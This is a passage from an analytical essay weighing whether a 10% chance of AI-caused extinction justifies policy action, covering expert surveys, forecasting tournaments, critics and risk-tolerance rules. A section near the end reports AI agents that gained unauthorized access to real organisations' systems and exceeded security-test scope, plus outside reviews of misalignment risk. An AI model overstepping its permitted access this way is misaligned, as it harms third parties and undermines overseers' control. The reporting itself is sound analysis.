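The respondents also disagreed about whether AI development should slow down. Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 38% chose somewhat or much faster, and the rest chose the current pace. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so many researchers evidently wanted more work on the risk without wanting slower development.

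### Who replied, and what they were asked

About 15% of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey did so. Grace argues that this is normal for a survey sent to 20,000 people, for which one analysis predicts a response rate of about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a rate of 4%. A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't.

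AI Impacts tried to prevent selection bias by describing the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", with no mention of risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so very few could have quit because of the questions about extinction. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the median estimate among those who had hardly thought about them was still 5%.

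This is a strong defense of the 5% median. It helps Krueger less, because the share of respondents who answered 10% or more is so close to half that correcting a modest bias could bring it below half. If the most interested tenth of respondents had all answered 10% or more on the question about control, leaving them out would reduce the share from 51.4% to about 46%. Other gaps in the sample may have lowered the share, since researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates.

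Two results from self-selected groups show how much selection can matter, though neither is evidence about AI researchers in general. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the direct question before the discussion began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range, around ten times that of the AI researchers. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

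Several researchers objected to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything. The question with five outcomes does tell respondents to assume this, but the direct questions about extinction do not, and their mean answers were higher.

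Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, since the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction. His complaint is fair because two people who both answer 10% may have different disasters in mind, and neither had to describe one. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. The survey's length supports his doubt, as AI Impacts estimated that half of the participants would finish within about 16 minutes.

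Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey and suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. Junior people did reply more often, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to respond. But this made little difference to the answers, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Among all respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56.3% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least twenty years in their field. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well have answered differently.

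Other critics objected that AI Impacts has received funding from groups that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Grace replied to Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. She added in her FAQ that much of the money went to paying participants in order to reduce bias. The funding may help explain why AI Impacts asked about extinction, but it is harder to see how it would have changed the answers of thousands of researchers.

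The sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, and Grace lists it among the survey's main weaknesses. The clearest example comes from questions about automation rather than extinction. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

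Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect on estimates of extinction. They gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". These people put the risk from AI nearly a million times lower than people who got the usual question. Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. That is a good point about the median. She also notes that AI researchers are more used to numbers than the public, and that nobody she knows of has replicated the result.

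Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave higher estimates, with a median of 9%, than those who had thought about it little, whose median was 5%. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time on them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lends some support to the first explanation. It found that many skilled AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so some of the low estimates may come from people who have never examined the arguments for a high one.

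Grace and colleagues also report a much more dramatic comparison, in which 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of such machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The 71% figure is hard to reconcile with the 5% median they report for people who had thought more, so it is safer not to use it.

### The persuasion tournament

The AI Impacts respondents answered alone, so they didn't hear anyone else's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 partly to see what would happen when forecasters heard each other's reasons. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions about world events, and experts on dangers to humanity.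 Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later in mixed teams where they tried to persuade each other.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

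The experts' estimate was above Sanders's 10% only for the lesser disaster. This is surprising because the experts were not a representative sample of the field. About 42% of them had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and one would expect that to raise their estimates. Their 3% estimate leaves out disempowerment, which the AI Impacts questions include, and this may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

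The experts remained more worried than the superforecasters, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. One possible reason is that most participants had to forecast dozens of questions and could not spend long on any one.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project on AI alone. It recruited eleven people who were worried about an AI catastrophe by 2100 and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them work through their disagreement together. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group ended with a median of 20% and the skeptics with 0.12%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure disagreement among experts at large. But the project makes it unlikely that the two sides differ merely because they haven't heard each other's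 arguments, and longer discussion probably won't bring experts to agree on a number.

### The newest forecasts, from 2026

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 survey took place when ChatGPT was less than a year old, so it is an increasingly dated guide to what publishing researchers think. More recent evidence comes from smaller panels, whose organizers asked about catastrophes short of extinction.

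One of these panels made headlines in July 2026, when Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported its estimated one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked the panel's 272 international experts about 24 kinds of risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that they used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's.

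Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. But *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. A very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. These forecasts are serious and may justify a good deal of regulation, but they provide almost no support for a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity.

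The other panel is closer to Sanders's subject. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, weeks after Sanders's posts, it asked them about catastrophe, again defined as AI killing more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows that the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

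If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, those figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one on this scale could happen.

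The median expert's estimate matched Sanders's 10% only under rapid AI progress. It covered the rest of the century and included disasters that up to 90% of humanity might survive. The chance of extinction must be lower, because extinction is only one of the outcomes that meet the definition. Even assuming rapid progress, the experts' estimate was far below Hubinger's for the next decade.

The experts' overall estimate depends on which scenario they expect. Someone who considers the two equally likely would estimate about 6% by 2100, but the experts probably leaned toward slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, weeks earlier, the median expert had given 2050 as the year by which AI is as likely as not to beat strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming that it happens this century.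 They gave only a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2039. People with that view would hardly expect AI to match the best humans at physical work as well by 2030, so their combined estimate is presumably closer to 2% than to 10%. Anyone who thinks the panel is underestimating the pace of AI has reason to favor a higher estimate.

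## Whether these probabilities can guide policy

Surveys and forecasting panels show what experts believe, but Sanders's second premise, that those beliefs deserve weight, needs a separate defense. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers at Princeton, argue against that premise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept his third premise, writing that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority for society, but they deny that anyone has good grounds for the 10% figure.

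Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard than private forecasters. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them, because people are free to ignore them. But a government that restricts people based on a probability estimate has to justify that estimate to those the restriction harms, such as companies that want to release their AI models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

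### Past frequencies, models and track records

People usually defend a probability by counting how often similar things have happened, by calculating it from a model that has passed tests, or by pointing to a forecaster's good record.

Past frequencies work well for car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor guess that estimates might vary by 20% depending on which accidents the insurer counts. They work less well for wars and revolutions, because it is harder to say which past events are similar. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much with the two main unknowns, whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

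The absence of past disasters is also poor evidence of safety. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would be based on today's technology, and people who worry about extinction are concerned about future AI.

Scientists can sometimes use a model to estimate the probability of an event that has never been recorded. No recorded asteroid impact has ended a civilization, but they can estimate how often one should happen by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how much dust would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The danger from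 AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no one has a reliable theory of either.

Some forecasters have built models anyway. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but stressed that the uncertainty about the inputs spans several orders of magnitude. A model like this at least shows readers which assumptions produce the answer, so they can change the ones they doubt. But there are no past outcomes to test it against, as there are in the asteroid case.

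Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the 2022 persuasion tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind, and found little agreement even within one group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The written reasons were mostly speculation, such as a scenario in which AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold and accidentally wipes out humanity.

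A forecaster's good record on other questions would not settle who is right. If someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections has little to do with aliens. The same doubt now applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds.

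Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's track record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, telling from their scores who is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion with another common rule.

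This argument is weaker against a 10% estimate than it looks. The numbers are so large because very few of the imagined questions are about rare events. Suppose instead that someone gives a 10% chance to each of 29 independent events. If those forecasts are sound, the chance that none of the events will happen is below 5%. With forecasts of 1%, it takes about 300 events to bring that chance below 5%. A test using unlikely events could therefore catch someone who exaggerates as much as Sanders's critics suspect. But it could not show that the person's skill carries over to forecasting extinction, so the lack of comparable cases remains the main problem.

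An extinction estimate, then, has none of the usual grounds. It is an informed opinion about a mechanism that has never operated in full.

### Whether the errors lean upward

Narayanan and Kapoor think experts' estimates of AI risk tend to be too high, an error that averaging many opinions would not correct. People often become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, and someone who believes that can easily believe it might end the world too. They also suspect that giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. Scoring rules also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover from the penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to choose the high end of the range.

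These are good reasons for suspicion, but there is little evidence that the bias is large. The median in the AI Impacts survey was 5% even among researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines, and they had no commitment to signal. Hinton also gives a lower figure in public than in private, while signaling would make the public figure higher. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they set this possibility aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

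Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys of researchers and reject policies that restrict AI development. They say governments should instead choose measures that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also write that restricting development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked whether policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule protects against doing too much about a small risk but offers no similar protection against doing too little about a large one.

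### What remains without the number

Someone who rejects the 10% estimate has no better grounds for 0.01%, and none for zero. A government that does nothing about AI is also acting on a judgment about the risk, even if nobody has written it down.

Governments have acted before on expert opinion about events that had never happened. In 1969 NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts after they returned from the Moon, in case they had brought back harmful microbes. No earlier crew had landed there, so NASA had no record from which to calculate the odds. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons even though there had never been a nuclear war between superpowers. In both cases officials relied on experts who understood how the harm could occur.

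Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the quarantine was a small burden on a few people, whereas stopping AI development would be a large burden on a great many. That seems right, and it suggests that governments need stronger justification for more burdensome measures. An uncertain expert opinion may be enough to justify talks between governments, which impose little burden, but a long halt to AI development would need much stronger justification.

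The numbers may still be worth keeping, even for people who distrust them. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts let others track who has been right about AI progress. An expert who says only that the danger is "serious" can never be proved wrong. This is a good reason to ask experts for numbers on questions that will be answered in a year or two. It applies less well to extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened.

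People can also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word for estimates about a thousand times lower. According to Axios, people in AI labs can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while the public takes it as a safety warning.

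In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a way to separate the two meanings. He describes a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the higher one Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against that outcome. Someone who must give a single probability might say 1 in 3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that answer doesn't show how much is unknown.

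To apply this to AI, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The three add up to 1, and the probability is C / (C + N). Two experts can then both say 10% and mean very different things:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
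| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 10% | 0.1% | 99.1% |

The first expert has strong evidence that people will be safe, while the second has hardly any evidence in either direction. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Zeng Yi's remark on the April panel about the lack of evidence for safety comes close to answering the second question.

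Lohn thinks high Plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively. Governments should be careful about that, since almost anything is plausible to someone who knows little about it, and no government can prepare for everything it cannot rule out. They also need some positive evidence of the danger. Lohn also admits that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that policymakers should treat all of them with skepticism.

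The second premise is therefore defensible as a claim that experts' estimates show the risk is worth taking seriously, but much harder to defend as a claim that they show the risk is 10% rather than 1%. Sanders's argument depends on something closer to the stronger claim because it starts from a particular number.

### The objection from critics of AI hype

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, don't think the experts deserve a hearing on this subject. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they mock inflated claims about AI. In the episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, recorded on 4 May 2026, they played clips from the Sanders panel and argued over them with Maréchal, a tech policy researcher from Northeastern University.

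Part of their complaint is that talk of extinction repeats what the industry says about itself. If a company wants investors to believe its machines will replace all human labor, it benefits from warnings that assume the same thing. Maréchal said Silicon Valley presents this future as both wonderful and terrifying, but always as inevitable. Hanna thought the panel had no good evidence for it. Companies often write the tests that their systems pass, the answers may be in the training data, and a high score on a coding test does not show that a system can do a programmer's job.

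The point about tests is serious, but the point about motives is weaker, because a claim that suits a company can still be true, and companies disagree about which claims suit them. Jensen Huang, who stands to sell more chips than anyone if AI succeeds, calls the idea of AI ending humanity nonsense. Maréchal also overstated the case against that idea by citing an "overwhelming scientific consensus", since nearly half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave it at least a 10% chance.

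The critics also objected that Sanders and his guests blamed AI itself for dangers that people create. Maréchal noted that nobody discusses nuclear weapons as if they had intentions, because everyone understands that people decide how many to build and when to use them. Talk of a machine that takes over can shift blame away from the people who build and sell it.

This is a fair criticism of some of the panel's language, but not of what Sanders asked for, because he holds named executives responsible for what their systems do. On 10 August 2026 he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted their companies' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous, and told them to "stand by your words."

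Their last objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from other problems. Hanna said that California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, had crowded out work on discrimination, labor protections and copyright. When asked for the most important issues facing humanity, Maréchal named the tech industry's influence over the US government, the treatment of immigrants and the war with Iran. Bender pointed out that one of Senator Chuck Schumer's nine AI forums had dealt entirely with extinction and similar risks, so Sanders's claim that the Senate had never seriously discussed the subject looks overstated.

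Sanders's own record is the best reply, and the critics conceded much of it. "He talks about data centers, he talks about labor," Hanna said, though she was frustrated that he made these points as asides. Maréchal had attended a press conference Sanders held with union leaders a few weeks earlier and was impressed. Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centers would affect both kinds of harm. An evening on extinction takes time from other issues, but the critics offered no evidence that he had done less for workers since he took up the subject. Axios reported in September that jobs, electricity costs and data centers had already turned many Americans against AI before most of them heard about extinction, so the newer fear had evidently not kept people from worrying about these problems.

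### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The critics would have a stronger case if forecasters had badly overestimated progress.

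Some forecasts have greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Solutions to open problems also weaken Hanna's objection to tests, because no training data contained the answers.

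Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was close on most of the other tests and 20 percentage points too low on one. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment so far. People seem to have been better at predicting AI's abilities one year ahead than two, and fairly good at predicting how slowly the economy would respond.

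Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who uses extinction estimates to trust forecasting experts over AI experts. They also wrote that forecasters can show skill at predicting AI milestones, but not extinction. The superforecasters predicted milestones less accurately than the AI experts did, which is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' very low extinction estimate of 0.38%. But a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI will progress and still be right about whether it would turn on people.

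The scoring suggests that estimates that depend on slow progress are too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, thought a catastrophe this century was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. But the panel answered in May and June 2026, when its members had already seen much of what surprised earlier forecasters. Todd's results therefore justify raising a low estimate by an amount that nobody can calculate, but they do not establish a 10% chance.

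### The 2026 incidents and the reviews by METR

The panel's examples of AI acting against people's wishes involved an inbox and an experiment. By the end of the summer there were better examples, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organizations.

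Sanders took the incidents as proof that companies were losing control. In his August letter, he wrote that AI capabilities had reached a critical threshold and told the companies to pause. The details support a more limited conclusion. In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet, so the models may not have understood that the targets were real. These cases fit Hanna's remark in May that what matters with AI agents is what people connect them to and how much control they hand over. In the British tests, the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, and the usual safeguards were off.

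The incidents make it more believable that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents within limits, which is one step toward a high estimate. They also give a first, rough idea of frequency, though it depends heavily on where one looks. Nine runs out of 43 is about one in five, but when Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work, it found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Neither rate is much help in estimating the risk of extinction, because going beyond the limits of a security test is far from permanently taking control from people. Less reassuringly, Anthropic found its four cases only by searching old transcripts, and one from January went unnoticed until August.

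METR's president, Chris Painter, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

METR's reviews come closest to an outside check on the danger from current models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human wishes was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their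 review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

The risk from July's models can be low even if the risk over ten years is 10%, and Hubinger believes both. METR's reason for its rating, that the models have limited ability, matters more than the rating itself. If good training were keeping the models safe, it might continue to do so as they improved. But there is no such hope if they are safe only because their ability is limited, since the companies are working to remove those limits.

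METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to Anthropic's data, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they did, a rating of "low" could be out of date by the next model.

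## Whether a 10% chance is enough to require action

Sanders's third premise is that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity would be too high to accept without action. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject the 10% figure, agree with this premise. But it leaves open how much a government should give up to reduce such a risk, and whether 1% would also be too high. To answer those questions, a government needs a general rule about which risks to act on. Sanders never stated one, but his argument could rest on expected loss, a tolerable-risk limit, or a precautionary rule for irreversible harm.

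### Three rules for acting on a risk

Economists usually work with expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing 100 lives counts as an expected loss of ten lives. A government that follows this rule takes a precaution whenever the expected loss it prevents is worth more than the precaution costs, so the probability alone doesn't decide whether to act. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have governments spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they ignored the people of the far future.

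Safety regulators often use a tolerable-risk limit, the highest yearly chance of death that they accept for people exposed to a hazard. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out its approach in 1992 for nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, and later extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Its limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, and it ordinarily treats any higher risk as unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe a middle region below the limit where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. Risks below about one in a million a year are broadly acceptable.

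Precautionary rules deal with harm that nobody can undo. The best-known is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A similar rule for AI would require governments to take cost-effective precautions against extinction before anyone proves the danger is real.

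The May argument, as others paraphrased it, resembles a tolerable-risk limit because it gives a level of risk and treats it as unacceptable. Sanders's own words in December fit the precautionary rule better. In a speech scheduled for Wednesday 2 December 2026 (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*), he called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), which quotes the speech at length, puts it on Tuesday. Sanders said that some people would call him an alarmist and that the experts' fears might be "misplaced", but "I would rather be safe than sorry."

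In the speech, Sanders said "maybe" the fears were misplaced, which suggests that he doesn't know whether the experts are right and doesn't want to wait to find out. Shortly after the speech he said, in TMZ's paraphrase, that the danger is too serious to ignore even if the experts prove wrong. On its own, that remark could mean that he would act on an estimate he knew to be far too high, but the speech suggests a more modest position.

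"Better safe than sorry" is a sensible attitude to a 10% risk, but it doesn't specify how large a risk must be to justify action. It would equally justify acting on a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and almost any new technology carries a risk that small. A precautionary rule therefore needs a minimum level of risk, below which governments may ignore the danger. The 10% figure in Sanders's May argument helps here, because hardly anyone would set the minimum that high.

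In the speech, Sanders also compared AI companies to a toy manufacturer whose product kills children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick. He said the government would investigate the manufacturer and close the restaurant. In both cases, people have already been hurt, so the examples don't show why a government should act before any harm occurs. New medicines are a better comparison, because governments review and approve them before release and expect the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe before patients take it. In a Senate speech on 22 June, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders proposed that the government also review and approve AI products before companies release them.

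### The sums at 10% and at 0.38%

About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of about 830 million lives. That is more than a hundred times the worldwide death toll of Covid-19, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts at more than 7 million in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

The expected loss is the same whether the 10% covers a decade or a century. But the time horizon matters for the comparison with HSE's limit, which is a yearly figure. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. The table spreads each estimate evenly over its period. It includes two lower estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's 3% and the median superforecaster's 0.38%, both for extinction by 2100.

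| Chance of extinction | Period | Expected deaths | Yearly risk | Multiple of HSE's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 830 million | 1.05% | 105 |
| 10% | 30 years | 830 million | 0.35% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 years | 830 million | 0.105% | 10.5 |
| 3% | 78 years | 249 million | 0.039% | 3.9 |
| 0.38% | 78 years | 32 million | 0.005% | 0.5 |

A 10% chance is far above the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year over any period people normally have in mind. It would have to be spread over more than a thousand years to fall that low. Sanders doesn't give a period, which makes his figure hard to interpret, but the omission therefore does little to weaken this part of his argument.

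The limit can also be applied to estimates below 10%, which the "even 10%" argument does not cover. A 5% chance over a century is about five times the limit. A 1% chance over a century is almost exactly at the limit, and a 1% chance over a decade is ten times the limit. Someone who accepts HSE's standard and thinks the risk is 1% in the next ten years therefore has to agree with Sanders that it is unacceptable.

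At the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, the argument is weaker but still has some force. The yearly risk would be about half of HSE's limit, so HSE's rule would no longer make it unacceptable. It is still about fifty times the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable, so governments should reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. That might mean inspections and safety research, but probably not giving up the technology. The expected loss of 32 million lives is still more than four times the death toll of Covid-19. The yearly risk would also be higher if most of the danger fell in a few years. If all of the 0.38% fell within one decade, the yearly risk in that decade would be nearly four times the limit.

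HSE did not design its limit for risks like human extinction. Its consultation drew more than 150 responses, and none identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties, but the respondents were presumably not considering extinction. Engineers usually apply such limits to a particular site whose equipment has failed before, and Stanley and colleagues argue that people misuse them even there. A limit on each person's risk also treats a hazard that kills one person in 10,000 every year the same as one with a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everybody. Most people would think the second is worse, because no one would be left to recover from it. If it is worse, a limit for extinction should be stricter than HSE's, which would strengthen Sanders's argument.

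### The aircraft comparison

Axios made a similar point by imagining Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the company's next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, and that nobody at Boeing has worked out how to prevent it. Almost nobody would accept those odds for a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, so it seems strange to accept them for AI.

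The detail about the *next* generation makes the comparison fairer to Evan Hubinger, whose warning prompted it, because he considers the risk from existing AI models low. Passengers who heard the announcement would have good reason to ask why Boeing was still building the next plane, even though they had no reason to get off the one they were on.

The comparison fails in several ways, at least one of which strengthens Sanders's case. Passengers can decline to fly, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with superintelligence. A farmer who has never used a chatbot would be as exposed as the engineers who built the superintelligence. Regulators usually hold imposed risks to a stricter standard than chosen ones. There is also little sign that the public has accepted the risk. In a Politico poll that Giella cites, about two out of three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced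 AI could destroy humanity.

The 10% figure for AI is also a total risk, whereas people naturally hear the aircraft figure as the risk for each flight. Someone who took ten flights, each with a 10% chance of crashing, would have about a 65% chance of dying.

The biggest problem for Sanders is that passengers lose little when an aircraft is grounded, because they can take another plane or a train. If AI is delayed, people may die of diseases it could have cured, and no other technology may be able to cure them as soon. Someone with a fatal illness might reasonably board a dangerous plane to reach the only hospital that can treat it. Sanders allows that AI might bring similar benefits. In his June speech he asked whether it would help to "eliminate poverty and extend our life expectancy", though he was arguing about who should own the technology, not whether to delay it.

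### Pascal's mugging

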